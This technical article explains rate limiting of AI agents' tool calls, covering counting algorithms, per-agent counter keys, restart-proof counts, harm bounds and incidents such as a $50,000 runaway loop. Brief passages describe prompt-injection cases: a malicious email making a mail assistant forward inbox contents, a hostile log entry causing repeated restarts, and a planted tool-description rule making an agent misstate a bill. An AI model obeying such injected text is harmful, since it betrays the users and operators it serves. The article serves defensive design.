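# Rate limits on AI agent actions: counting windows, per-agent counters and counts that survive restarts

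## What a rate limit on an AI agent is and what it is for

A rate limit is a cap on how many times something may happen in a period of time, such as five password attempts an hour or a thousand web requests a minute. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, often for hours with nobody watching. A rate limit on an agent caps how often it can take those actions. If the operator (the company or person running the agent) sets a limit of 20 emails an hour, a twenty-first email within the hour does not go out, whatever reason the model gives for sending it.

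### One turn of an agent

A language model produces text, and text alone cannot send an email. So a developer writes a function that can, and gives the model a description of it: its name, its purpose, the arguments it takes. Such a function is a tool, and a tool call is the model's request to use it. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe the core of an agent as a loop of planning, action and tool calling. Take an agent that answers a shop's customer mail. One turn of its loop runs like this:

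1. The software around the model sends it the task, the conversation so far and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a proposed call: the name of the send tool, with recipient, subject and body filled in.
3. The software checks that the tool exists, that the arguments make sense and that this agent may use it.
4. The limiter looks up how many emails the agent has sent in the past hour. Below 20, it adds one to the count and lets the call through. At 20, it refuses.
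5. The software runs the call and the email leaves.
6. The outcome (a confirmation, an error or a refusal) goes back to the model as text, and the next turn begins.

The limiter sits between the proposal and the action, so its count does not depend on whether the model follows instructions. A limit written only in the prompt, such as no more than 20 emails an hour, is not enforced. The model may lose track of it over a long conversation, and a hostile incoming email may lead the model to ignore it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks from a non-profit that publishes guidance for developers, gives similar advice about permissions, which is to enforce them in the systems that receive the calls rather than leave the decision to the model. However, the limiter counts only what passes through it. If the agent can also run shell commands, it may have a second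 way to send mail, and the operator has to close that route or count it too.

An operator chooses five settings:

- What the limiter counts. Calls to the send tool are the obvious choice, but one call can address 500 people, so a count of recipients may fit the risk better. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, gives each tool call its own cost and caps the sum. A message to 500 people could then cost 500.
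- The counter key, which is the label under which calls count together: this agent, this customer, this tool, or some combination.
- The limit, *N*. Here it is 20.
- The window, *W*. Here it is one hour.
- The response to a call over the limit. The software can refuse it and tell the model so, hold it until there is room, stop the agent, or ask a person.

Let *n*(*t*) be the number of calls that ran under one counter key in the period of length *W* ending at time *t*. A strict limit of *N* calls per period of length *W* holds if *n*(*t*) ≤ *N* at every time *t*. Some common counting methods enforce this limit only approximately.

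### Other controls on the same agent

Operators use several other controls that look like rate limits, and people often use the names loosely. The controls differ most clearly in what has to happen before a blocked agent may send again.

| Control | Example rule for the email agent | What lets it send again |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most 20 emails in an hour | Time passes |
| Permission | May write to existing customers only | Someone changes the rule |
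| Budget | At most 300 emails for this mailing | Someone raises the total |
| Cap on steps | At most 100 turns per task | A new task starts |
| Cap on simultaneous calls | At most 3 emails in the process of sending | One of them finishes |
| Circuit breaker | Stop after 5 failed sends in a row | A waiting period ends, or someone resets it |

A permission determines whether an agent may do something at all, and a rate limit cannot replace it. OWASP gives the example of a mail assistant meant to summarise incoming messages, whose developer chose an extension that can also send them. A malicious email tricks the model into forwarding sensitive contents of the inbox to an attacker. OWASP lists three ways to avoid this: using an extension that can only read mail, giving it read-only access to the account, or having a person press "send" on each draft. It lists a rate limit on sending separately,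 as a way to reduce the damage. This seems right, since any limit above zero would still allow a single email with the customer list attached. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: rate limiting reduces the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. Being under a limit also doesn't make an action acceptable. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that runs agents, a budget limits how much already permitted work may run but does not authorise any work.

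A rate limit caps how fast an agent acts, and a budget caps how much it does in total, so using both prevents problems that either would miss alone. At 20 emails an hour, the agent can send 480 in a day and about 14,400 in a month without exceeding its rate limit. A budget of 300 would stop it after 15 hours at full speed. But the budget alone would let the agent send all 300 in the first minute, before anyone had read one.

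Caps per task leave a different gap, because they don't limit how many tasks an agent runs. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, limits each task run in its experiments to 100 steps, 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds. Those limits are sensible for one task, but an agent that finished a task every two minutes could make 12,000 tool calls an hour without exceeding any of them.

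A cap on simultaneous calls limits how many run at once but does little to limit the total. An agent restricted to three sends at a time, each taking one second, can still make 10,800 an hour. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an agent operator's bill, sets separate limits on consecutive tool-using turns, calls within a turn and total calls. Its strictest preset sets these at 3, 2 and 10, and its most relaxed at 10, 5 and 30. The limit within a turn is meant to contain parallel bursts, because a model can propose several calls at once.

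"Circuit breaker" is the name people use most loosely. In software engineering, it usually means a component that stops calling a service after repeated failures. The "cost circuit breaker" in *Persistent Billable State* instead ends the session once spending passes 5, 10 or 50 cents, depending on the preset, which makes it a budget by the table above. It blocks later calls but cannot undo the one that exceeded the limit. An ordinary circuit breaker would miss some of the worst email loops, because when an agent sends one customer the same apology a thousand times, every send is recorded as a success.

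### From protecting the server to containing the agent

Web services rate-limit their clients to protect a shared server. The clients are strangers, and one of them could use up capacity that the others need, through malice or a bug. Model providers have the same worry about their users. OWASP's *Input threats* lists rate limits among the access and volume controls that help defend a model against attack.

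An operator who limits its own agent is trying to limit the harm the agent could do. Even if the mail server can deliver 10,000 messages an hour, the operator worries about what those messages would contain, who would receive them and what they would cost. The right limit therefore depends much more on how much harm the operator can absorb before someone steps in than on the server's capacity.

OWASP's case for rate limiting is that fewer bad actions in a given period leave more opportunity to discover them through monitoring before they do significant damage. The extra time helps only if a person or an alarm is watching. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* makes a related case for budgets, which give a mechanical point where an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. A rate limit can serve the same purpose if the operator treats the first refusal as a signal and investigates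 it. The underlying concern is excessive agency, the risk that an application's freedom to act turns a bad model output into real damage. It rose from sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list to third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

A case from September 2026 shows that an agent can cause harm without an attacker. An accounting agent fell into a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software services) in under an hour, or more than 250 a minute. The cloud charges came to about $50,000, an average of roughly $3.30 per call, and the loop disrupted live business transactions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

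Churchill (2026) adds details, which he attributes to the same report, in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a post on the blog of a company that runs agents. The agent was reconciling anomalies in a financial-services firm's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. The formatting tool it called on the record failed, and it kept trying to force a correction. It also had direct read and write access to internal billing databases.

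The problem was the number of calls, and neither account suggests that any single call lay outside the agent's permissions. Churchill argues that spending alerts would have come too late, and that the operator needed both a cumulative budget and a cap on the call rate, with the check made before each paid action. A cap of 60 calls an hour would have held that hour's bill to about $200 at the same average price. Neither account gives the agent's usual volume, so it is unclear whether 60 calls would have been enough for its normal work. A rate limit would have done less to prevent the disrupted transactions, because sixty bad writes to a live billing database can still do plenty of harm. For those, Churchill recommends changing the agent's permissions by narrowing its access and having a person or a second check apply any correction it proposes.

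### How often agents overrun

The best evidence that this incident is part of a pattern is *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of cases in which agents spent more money or used more model tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than their operators intended. It lists 63 confirmed overruns in 21 software projects between 2023 and early 2026.

Khan searched GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, for public agent projects with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Khan kept projects that had a budget, cost or token-limit setting, or a bug report whose title mentioned overspending. Khan then searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These are the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5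 borderline cases. The sums are mostly far below the accounting agent's. The largest loss is about $2,150, from one user; another user spent $235 in four days.

A second person labelled the cases without seeing Khan's labels. Agreement on the type of case (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment, feature request) was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. However, the headline count of 63 does not follow directly from these labels. Of the 110 entries, 82 carry one of the two bug labels, and Khan acknowledges that no single column of the published data yields 63. The kappa therefore supports the labels but not the exact count, which depends on further sorting by Khan.

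Agreement on what went wrong was weaker, with a kappa of 0.44. The largest groups, across all 110 entries, are:

- retry loops, 27 entries
- poor visibility of costs, 22
- runaway growth in the text that the agent feeds to the model, 13
- growth in storage, 13
- no budget feature at all, 12
- delegation from one agent to others, 11

The raters agreed only moderately, so the group sizes are rough and the order of adjacent groups on the list means little. Retry loops are still a large group, which matters for rate limits because a loop makes many calls and a limiter counts calls. Counting calls works less well for other groups. In one entry, a single call to a model consumed up to 2 million tokens, and a limiter that counted calls would have recorded it as one call.

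Khan says the catalogue shows that overruns recur, not how common they are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported overruns, then searched them using overrun-related terms, and there is no count of the agent runs that went fine. As a partial check, Khan drew a second sample of 20 popular agent projects without using the budget keywords, read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports and found qualifying cases in 12 of the 20 projects. This makes it less likely that the search terms produced the pattern, but only one person coded the sample, and that person worked from just the title and first comment for more than half of the cases. Khan also reports no case in which a project prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. I would expect that result even if prevention were common, because prevented overruns rarely produce bug reports.

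### Three conditions

A limit of 20 emails an hour bounds the damage only if the 20 is real, and that takes three things.

To keep the count correct, the limiter has to check the count and record the call in one indivisible step. Suppose the limit is 20, the count is 19 and two calls arrive together. If the limiter reads the count for both calls before it records either, both go out and the total is 21. Khan's delegation group includes failures of this kind, where agents working in parallel draw on the same budget.

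If the email agent can start five helpers, each with a fresh counter, the six of them can send 120 emails an hour instead of 20. To prevent this, the operator has to assign the counter key, count the helpers' emails under their parent's key, and make sure no agent can pick a new key for itself.

The count must also survive restarts. A counter in the agent's own memory goes back to zero when the program crashes, so an agent limited to 20 emails an hour can send 80 if it restarts three times in that hour. The limiter must store the count where it will remain after the program stops, and read it back before allowing the next email.

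## How calls are counted within a window

When an operator limits an agent to 10 emails a minute, the limiter can count emails by clock minute, over the 60 seconds before each call, or with an approximation of one of these that uses fewer computing resources. Under the same limit, one method can let 20 emails out within a second, while another never lets out more than 10 in any 60 seconds.

The same example illustrates all the methods below. The email agent has a limit of *N* = 10 and a window of *W* = 60 seconds. All times are in seconds after noon. At second 59, after several idle minutes, the agent sends ten emails and then keeps trying to send more. Two calls exactly 60 seconds apart belong to different 60-second periods. The limiter handles one call at a time, and refused attempts don't change the count unless stated otherwise.

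### Fixed window

A fixed window needs two stored numbers: the count, and the time at which the current window began. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, a design paper for web services, puts this at 16 bytes per counter. For each call, the limiter does the following:

1. Round the current time down to a multiple of *W*, which gives the start of the current window.
2. If the stored start is older than that, store the new start and set the count to 0.
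3. If the count is below *N*, add 1 and let the call run. Otherwise refuse it.

In the example, the ten emails at second 59 fill the window that runs from 0 to 60. At second 60 the count resets to zero and the agent sends ten more, for a total of 20 in one second. No 60-second period can contain more than that, because it overlaps at most two windows and each window allows at most *N* calls. The excess doesn't build up over time. An hour overlaps at most 61 windows, so the agent can send at most 610 emails an hour, compared with the 600 the operator probably intended.

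Some limiters start the window at the first call instead of on the clock. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, from the documentation of the Python library limits, gives the example of a first request at 00:00:45 that opens a window lasting until 00:01:45. This does little to prevent bursts. Under a limit of ten emails a minute, an agent can send one email at second 0, which opens the window, then nine more at second 59 and ten at second 60, so 19 still go out within a second.

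The same documentation suggests adding a shorter limit, such as 2 calls a second, to smooth out bursts. The 20 emails then take about eight seconds to send, but all still fall within one minute. An operator who uses a fixed window and wants to guarantee no more than 10 emails in any minute has to set the limit to 5, which halves what the agent can send in an hour.

### Sliding log

A sliding log stores the time of every call it has let through and looks back exactly *W* seconds from the present:

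1. Delete every timestamp that is *W* seconds old or older.
2. Count the timestamps that remain.
3. If there are fewer than *N*, store the current time and let the call run. Otherwise refuse it, and report how long it will be until the oldest timestamp expires.

In the example, the limiter refuses everything until second 119. The ten timestamps then expire together and ten more emails can go.

No 60-second period can hold more than 10 emails. If 11 had gone out in one, the first ten timestamps would all have been less than 60 seconds old when the limiter checked the eleventh, so it would have counted ten and refused. *N* is therefore a hard bound on the number of calls the limiter lets through in any window. But the timestamps record when the limiter let each call through, so calls that then wait in a queue may run closer together than their timestamps.

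Exact counting takes more memory. Guan allows 8 bytes per timestamp, so a full log takes 8*N* bytes, or 80 in the example. For a million users with a limit of 100 each, that comes to 800 MB, compared with 16 MB for fixed windows. Exact counting can also take more processing time. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021), from the engineers of a classroom app, describes a log kept in Redis, an in-memory database that many limiters use for shared counts. Deleting expired timestamps took longer the more of them there were, so the busiest clients put the most load on the limiter. ClassDojo switched to a sliding counter, and in tests under the same load the database's processor use fell from about 40% to about 1%.

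The space needed to store timestamps matters much less for an operator's own agents. A thousand agents, each limited to 1,000 calls an hour, need about 8 MB for timestamps, or somewhat more with the database's overhead.

A more relevant problem is that parallel tool calls can be undercounted. In Redis, the log is usually a sorted set, which keeps only one copy of each distinct entry. If the entry is just the time, two calls in the same millisecond count as one. Guan's main pseudocode has this weakness, and a footnote corrects it by making each entry a unique identifier. *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis* (Johnston, 2026) makes entries unique by adding a random number to the time.

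### A sliding log in Microsoft's code

Microsoft's *agentmesh-mcp* includes a sliding log written for agents. It is a library of security components for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and its version 3.2.1 is a public preview. The limiter keeps a separate list of timestamps for each agent identifier. A check runs as follows:

1. The limiter reads the system clock and cuts the time down to whole seconds. It cuts the window down in the same way.
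2. The store locks its table, so that no other check can run in the meantime, and finds the agent's list or creates an empty one.
3. It keeps only the timestamps for which the current time minus the timestamp is less than the window.
4. If the list still has as many entries as the limit allows, the store returns a refusal. The refusal includes a waiting time, which is the window minus the age of the oldest entry.
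5. Otherwise the store adds the current second to the list and returns permission, along with the number of calls left.

Suppose the agent has sent its ten emails at second 59 and tries again at second 80. The list holds ten timestamps and the oldest is 21 seconds old, so the code refuses the call with a wait of 39 seconds. At second 119 the timestamps are 60 seconds old, so step 3 removes them and the email goes out. A refused call doesn't reach step 5, so it leaves no timestamp, and the list never grows beyond *N* entries.

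Recording times in whole seconds weakens the guarantee slightly. If the agent sends ten emails at second 59.9, the code records them at 59. At second 119.0 it calculates their age as 60 seconds, when it is really 59.1, and lets ten more through. That makes 20 emails in less than a minute. The code therefore guarantees only that there are at most *N* calls in any period of *W* − 1 seconds, here 59. Setting the window to 61 seconds or storing milliseconds would restore the intended bound.

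With a window shorter than a second, the same rounding disables the limiter. The code rejects a window of zero at setup, but a half-second window passes that check and is later rounded down to zero. No timestamp is less than zero seconds old, so step 3 empties the list every time and the limiter never refuses a call. Checking the rounded value, or keeping the finer unit throughout, would prevent this. The two tests published with the code use windows of 60 and 10 seconds and a clock that starts on a whole second, so they would catch neither problem.

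The code also depends on the system clock, which other software can correct while the agent is running. If the clock jumps forward by a minute, entries expire from the log too early. A monotonic clock avoids this within one run of the program because it only moves forward, at a steady rate. Timestamps that must survive a restart need a different method.

### Sliding counter

A sliding counter estimates what a log would have counted, using only two totals. Let *P* be the number of calls in the previous fixed window, *C* the number so far in the current one, and *e* the seconds elapsed since the current window began:

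estimate = *P* × (1 − *e*/*W*) + *C*

The first term assumes that the agent spread its calls evenly over the previous window. A quarter of the way into the current window, the last 60 seconds include only three quarters of the previous one, so the formula counts three quarters of its calls. Desgats gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, so the next request will exceed the limit.

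The email agent does not spread its calls evenly. Its ten emails went out in the last second of the previous window, and the formula treats them as though they were leaving the 60-second period bit by bit from second 60 onwards. Suppose the limiter lets a call through if the estimate, with the new call included, is at most 10. The *k*th email in the new window then passes when

10 × (1 − *e*/60) + *k* ≤ 10, which means *e* ≥ 6*k*.

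So emails go out at seconds 66, 72, 78 and so on, with the ninth at second 114, which is 54 seconds into the window. Together with the ten at second 59, that makes 19 in 55 seconds. A tenth would have to wait until the current window ends, when the previous window's weight reaches zero. The worst case for this rule is therefore 2*N* − 1.

Many limiters compare the estimate with the limit before adding the new call, and let the call through if the estimate is below *N*. Johnston's code and the rule in the limits documentation both do this. Each email can then go out about six seconds sooner, the tenth passes just after the 54-second mark, and the worst case is 20. The documentation also rounds the estimate down to a whole number, which doesn't change the result because a number is below 10 exactly when its rounded-down value is.

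The formula can also be too strict. If the agent had sent its ten emails at second 0 instead of second 59, a log would have allowed ten more at second 60. With the new call included in the count, the sliding counter allows the first of them at second 66 and only nine by second 114.

Vendors sometimes overstate what this method guarantees. Kong's *Rate Limiting Advanced*, the documentation for a gateway product, recommends its sliding window, saying it keeps use from exceeding the configured rate. Kong's *Enterprise Rate Limiting Library* gives the same weighted formula as above. The formula keeps the estimated count within the limit, but the actual number of calls in a given minute can be nearly double the limit, as the email example shows.

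In ClassDojo's example, a client limited to 100 requests a minute makes 100 just before the window ends and can make 25 more about 16 seconds later. ClassDojo suggests splitting the window into shorter parts, counting each part separately, and applying the weight only to the oldest part. With two 30-second parts, the client is still blocked after those 16 seconds.

Shorter parts delay the extra calls but don't remove them. In the email example with 30-second parts, the limiter blocks everything until second 90, then lets emails out at 93, 96 and so on, with the ninth at second 117, so 19 emails still go out within 60 seconds. To guarantee the limit, the operator has to make the fully counted parts span a whole minute. A 72-second window made of six 12-second parts works because the current part and the five before it always reach back at least 60 seconds, so the agent can never send more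 than 10 emails in that time. The limiter needs seven small totals and no timestamps for this.

How far off the estimate is in practice depends on how evenly the calls arrive. Desgats, writing in June 2017 about the limiter at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites, reported an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources:

- The limiter wrongly allowed or wrongly limited 0.003% of requests, which is about 12,000.
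- The estimated rate differed from the true rate by 6% on average.
- Three sources got through while slightly over their limit, each by less than 15%.
- The limiter blocked no source that was under its limit.

This is good evidence that the method suited Cloudflare's web traffic in 2017, but weaker evidence that it suits agents. Many web clients probably never come near their limits, so even a crude estimate can easily classify their requests correctly. An agent that makes ten calls in one turn and then waits for the results breaks the assumption of even spacing much more often. Cloudflare also chose the method partly because its shared store could not carry out the several steps of a bucket method as one indivisible operation.

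### Token bucket

A token bucket holds permits, up to a capacity *b*, and gains new ones at a steady rate *r*. It stores the number of permits and the time of the last update, again 16 bytes by Guan's count. For each call:

1. Add *r* × (time since the last update) to the permits, but never go above *b*.
2. If there is at least one permit, remove one and let the call run. Otherwise refuse it.
3. Store the number of permits and the current time.

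Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, part of a tutorial on policies for agents, applies this to tool calls with a capacity of 3 and a refill of one permit a second. Three requests pass at once, and the limiter refuses the fourth and returns a wait time of one second. Guan's version lets a more demanding call take several permits. The bucket's capacity must then be at least the number of permits needed by the largest call the operator wants to allow, because a call that needs more than the capacity can never run.

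At the start of any period of length *t*, the bucket holds at most *b* permits, and at most *rt* more arrive during the period. Each call uses one permit, so the agent can make at most *b* + *rt* calls. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 10 a minute, the limit is 20 calls in a minute. In the example, ten emails go out at second 59 and then one every six seconds, so the nineteenth goes out at second 113 and the twentieth at second 119, exactly 60 seconds after the burst. If a minute includes both second 59 and second 119, it contains 20 emails. The convention used here puts those two moments in different periods, so the maximum is 19.

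So an operator who enters 10 for both settings, expecting ten emails a minute, can get almost twice that. A bucket gives a hard bound of *N* if *b* + *rW* is no more than *N*. A capacity of 5 with a refill of 5 a minute meets this condition but lowers the long-run rate to 300 emails an hour. A capacity of 1 with a refill of 10 a minute makes the agent wait at least six seconds between emails. This allows no more than 10 in any minute and keeps the long-run rate at 600 an hour, but the agent can never send two at once.

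Web services are drawn to buckets mainly because a bucket restores permits gradually. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections, used to count over windows that mostly lasted a week. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) describes subscribers who used up a week's limit in moments by repeating one request, and then could not get a certificate for days. A bucket would have given them another permit much sooner.

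The long lockout may be better for an operator trying to contain its own agent. Suppose an agent is allowed to send 240 emails a day and a loop sends them all in the first hour. A 24-hour log blocks further emails until the next day, which gives someone time to investigate. A bucket refilled at 10 an hour lets the loop keep sending an email every six minutes.

Let's Encrypt uses a compact form of the bucket called the generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA), which engineers originally designed for telecommunication networks. It replaces the permits and the update time with a single stored time, the theoretical arrival time or TAT. This is the moment at which the bucket would be full again. Let *T* be the time it takes to gain one permit, here 6 seconds, and let the tolerance be (*b* − 1) × *T*, here 54 seconds:

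1. If the current time is earlier than TAT minus the tolerance, refuse the call. The wait is the difference between the two.
2. Otherwise let the call run, and set TAT to *T* seconds after the current time or after the old TAT, whichever is later.

After the first email at second 59, TAT is 65, and after the tenth it is 119. An eleventh attempt in the same second fails because the next email is not allowed until second 65 (119 − 54), so the agent has to wait six seconds. The bucket with permits gives the same answer, but fanf (2024) points out in a blog post that GCRA needs half the storage. Let's Encrypt at one point held more than 30 million of these timestamps, and Frank reports no noticeable effect on the limiter's speed.

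Descriptions of GCRA often leave out details that a developer needs. The "whichever is later" in step 2 prevents an idle agent from saving up calls. Without it, TAT would be an hour behind the current time after an idle hour, and the agent could send more than 600 emails at once. A burst of ten requires a tolerance of nine intervals, because the first email needs none, and a tolerance of ten would allow eleven emails. Frank describes the waiting time as the difference between TAT and the current time, which is too long. In the example, the agent would wait 60 seconds, until the whole burst is available again, although it could send one email after six.

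Some documentation uses the name "leaky bucket", which can mean either of two methods. In the first, each call raises a level that drains at a steady rate, and the limiter refuses calls when the level is at capacity. This lets through the same calls as a token bucket, but the level tracks used capacity instead of remaining tokens. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA*, a 2015 explanation of these methods, warns against draining the level with a separate background process, because the limiter would wrongly refuse calls whenever that process fell behind. The limiter can avoid this by calculating the drained amount from the clock at each call. In the second method, a queue holds calls back and releases them at even intervals. Only the queue prevents bursts, although Johnston's comparison lists the leaky bucket as allowing none. The version that refuses calls starts empty, so with a capacity of 10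 it would let ten emails out at once.

### The methods compared

The table gives the results for *N* = 10 and *W* = 60 seconds. The third column shows when further emails go out after the agent sends ten, or as many as it can, at second 59.

| Method | Stored for each counter | Further emails go out at | Most in any 60 seconds | Hard bound of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Count and start time, 16 bytes | 60 (ten at once) | 20 | No |
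| Sliding log | Up to 10 timestamps, 80 bytes | 119 (ten at once) | 10 | Yes |
| Sliding counter, new call included in the estimate | Two totals | 66, 72 and so on | 19 | No |
| Sliding counter, new call left out | Two totals | Just after 60, 66 and so on | 20 | No |
| Token bucket, capacity 10, refill 10 a minute | Permits and a time, 16 bytes (GCRA: 8) | 65, 71 and so on | 19, or 20 counting both ends | No |
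| Token bucket, capacity 5, refill 5 a minute | The same | 71, 83 and so on | 9, or 10 counting both ends | Yes |

Johnston recommends the sliding counter as the default for web services because it balances accuracy and memory. This is reasonable for a service with millions of clients, where a few extra requests do no harm and the memory for exact counts adds up. An operator with a few hundred agents saves very little memory by approximating, and the agents' calls may be payments or emails to customers. A sliding log with fine-grained timestamps is the simplest choice if the limit has to hold in every period. A token bucket suits an agent that should recover gradually, provided the operator calculates the limit as *b* + *rW* instead of using the refill rate alone.

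### Whether refused attempts count

Failed calls should always count, because they can cost money and change things before they fail. Unlike a refused call, which never ran, a failed call ran, or may have run, before returning an error. A limiter that counted only successes could have missed much of the accounting agent's loop. An email whose confirmation never arrives should also count, since the customer may well have received it.

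Systems differ on whether refused calls count. Microsoft's log and Johnston's sliding counter don't count them. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Rate limits*, warns that unsuccessful requests count towards the per-minute limit, so resending continuously doesn't work. ClassDojo's counter adds 1 before it checks the estimate, so refusals count there too. Kong has a setting that controls whether they count.

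Whether refused calls count hardly matters for a fixed window, because the count goes back to zero at the reset. A token bucket normally takes no permit for a refused call. But with a sliding log or a sliding counter, counting refusals can block an agent indefinitely. Suppose the email agent tries again every second after its ten emails. By second 119, a log that records refusals has dropped the original ten timestamps but added 59 new ones, so it refuses again and keeps refusing for as long as the agent keeps trying. Kong warns of this effect in its own product, where every new window can reach the limit immediately and the gateway then denies every request.

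Kong's documentation is less clear about how long each refusal extends the wait. Kong's *Sliding window 500 reqs per hour* says that each request over the limit adds about 12 minutes, but by the published formula, one extra request after a full hour of 500 should add only about seven seconds (3,600 divided by 500). The 12 minutes must come from some other assumption, and an operator who relies on this setting should measure the delay first.

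Calls that run stay within the limit whether or not refused calls are counted, since counting refusals can only make the limiter stricter. Counting them also lets the operator see what the agent is attempting. Exim, a mail server program, has a "leaky" mode that stops updating a sender's recorded rate once it is above the limit, and a "strict" mode that counts every attempt. According to its documentation, leaky mode is generally better for clients that retry automatically, as most agents do. But in *Ratelimit doesn't work as expected*, a message to Exim's users, Brudenell (2019) recalls that in leaky mode the measured rate hovered just under the threshold and never seemed to cross it. Switching to strict mode solved the problem. Similarly, if an agent is limited to 10 emails a minute and refusals aren't counted, an alarm set to go off above 10 would stay silent, because an agent stuck in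 a loop would have the same count as a busy one.

One compromise that Exim's users had discussed years earlier was to count refused attempts but cap the recorded rate at 1.1 or 2 times the limit, so that a sender could recover quickly once it stopped. Tony (2005), in *Rate limiting*, doubted that this was useful and showed two rules side by side, a strict count that only raises a warning and a leaky count that refuses mail.

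The same arrangement works well for agents. One counter records the calls that ran and determines whether the next may run, so an agent that pauses gets its allowance back on time. Another records every attempt and alerts the operator when attempts far outnumber the calls that ran. An agent that sends 10 emails a minute while attempting 60 is probably stuck, and the operator still pays for the model call that produced each refused email.

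## What a limit bounds and how its size is chosen

An operator who knows how its limiter counts can work out in advance the most damage an agent could do before someone stops it. That maximum depends on the limit, the window, how long the operator takes to react, and how much harm one call can do.

### The harm bound

Let *D* be the time from the first harmful call to the moment someone stops the agent. Under a sliding log, no period of length *W* contains more than *N* calls. Divide *D* into consecutive periods of length *W*, the last of which may be shorter. The number of periods is *D*/*W* rounded up to a whole number, written ⌈*D*/*W*⌉, so

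calls before someone steps in ≤ *N* × ⌈*D*/*W*⌉

If no single call can do more than *h* of harm, the total harm is at most *N* × ⌈*D*/*W*⌉ × *h*.

Suppose an agent may send 5 emails a minute and the operator needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop it. The bound is 5 × 30 = 150 emails, and an agent that sends five at the start of every minute reaches it. If the operator adds a second limit of 40 emails an hour, the bound falls to 40, because the half hour fits inside one hour. The same agent then uses up its 40 emails at the start of the eighth minute and can send nothing more until the hour is over.

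The other counting methods give weaker bounds, and the difference is largest when the window is longer than the reaction time. With fixed windows, the agent could send 40 emails just before the hour and 40 just after it, so the bound for half an hour is 80. With a token bucket that holds 40 tokens and refills at 40 an hour, the bound is 60, because the agent could spend a full bucket of 40 and the 20 tokens added during the half hour.

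If *W* is at least as long as *D*, the bound is *N*. A limit therefore protects best when its window covers the operator's reaction time, so a limit per minute does little for an operator who looks at the agent once a day. *D* is usually the hardest number to estimate. It should be the longest plausible delay, including nights and weekends, because an agent can go wrong at 6 pm on a Friday. An alert on the first refusal can shorten *D* considerably, because a looping agent hits a limit of 5 a minute within the first minute, long before a customer complains.

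### Where counting calls helps little

The bound is useful only if *h*, the harm one call can do, is small. If one call can delete a production database, even a limit of one call a day allows that loss, so preventing it requires a permission check or a person's approval instead.

A similar problem arises when calls vary in size. Five bank transfers an hour could move $50 or $5 million. With a maximum of $200 per transfer, five transfers can move at most $1,000.

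Counting works much better when harm builds up over calls that are each acceptable alone. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious log entry that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together they keep the service offline. If a restart takes the service down for two minutes, a limit of two restarts an hour keeps downtime to four minutes in any hour.

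A limit on calls can't prevent harm that an agent causes without making extra calls. In one test by Du and colleagues, an attacker added a false rule to the description of a billing tool. The agent made the one call it was supposed to make and received the correct amount, $75.89. It then followed the false rule and told the user that the bill was $80.00.

### The $1.6 million weekend

A loop can also stay under its limit and run for days. Zuplo's *API Cost Protection*, a guide from a company that sells API gateways, retells a case that SD Times reported in March 2026. An unnamed company let agents use its AI service, which reviewed contracts at a cost of $1.58 per document. On a Friday evening, an agent hit a timeout and began retrying. The service processed one document more than a thousand times, and the same happened across a batch of a thousand contracts. The weekend's bill came to $1.6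 million. The agent had stayed within the rate limits, and the gateway had approved every request.

The total matches a thousand attempts on each of a thousand contracts, at $1.58 per attempt. Reviewing each contract once would have cost $1,580, so nearly all of the money was spent on repeat attempts.

It is less clear whether the loop was slow. If it ran for 60 hours, each contract came up about once every three and a half minutes, which is slow enough to stay under many limits. But the agent made about 280 calls a minute in total, so the rate limits must have been higher than that or counted something narrower than the agent's total.

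A limit of 100 reviews an hour would have let the real batch finish in 10 hours and held the 60-hour bill to about $9,500. That is still six times what the work should have cost, and the bill would have kept growing by up to $158 an hour. Derric Gilling, in an SD Times analysis that Zuplo quotes, is right that a rate limit "measures throughput, not waste", but his claim that a slow retry loop passes every rate limit is too strong.

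A budget handles this case better because it does not refill over time. A budget of $5,000 would have stopped the agent after about 3,160 calls, or roughly 11 minutes at its average pace. A maximum of three attempts per contract would have limited the bill to $4,740. The case deserves some caution because the company is unnamed, the figures are round, and Zuplo sells the kind of spending cap that its guide recommends. The arithmetic still applies to any expensive call that an agent can repeat.

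### Several windows at once

Operators rarely know whether they will take a minute or a weekend to react, so it makes sense to combine several windows. Each limit sets its own bound, and the smallest bound applies. The table shows the most emails an agent could send under three limits with exact counting.

| Time before someone stops the agent | 5 a minute | 40 an hour | 120 a day | All three together |
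|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 40 | 120 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 150 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| 8 hours | 2,400 | 320 | 120 | 120 |
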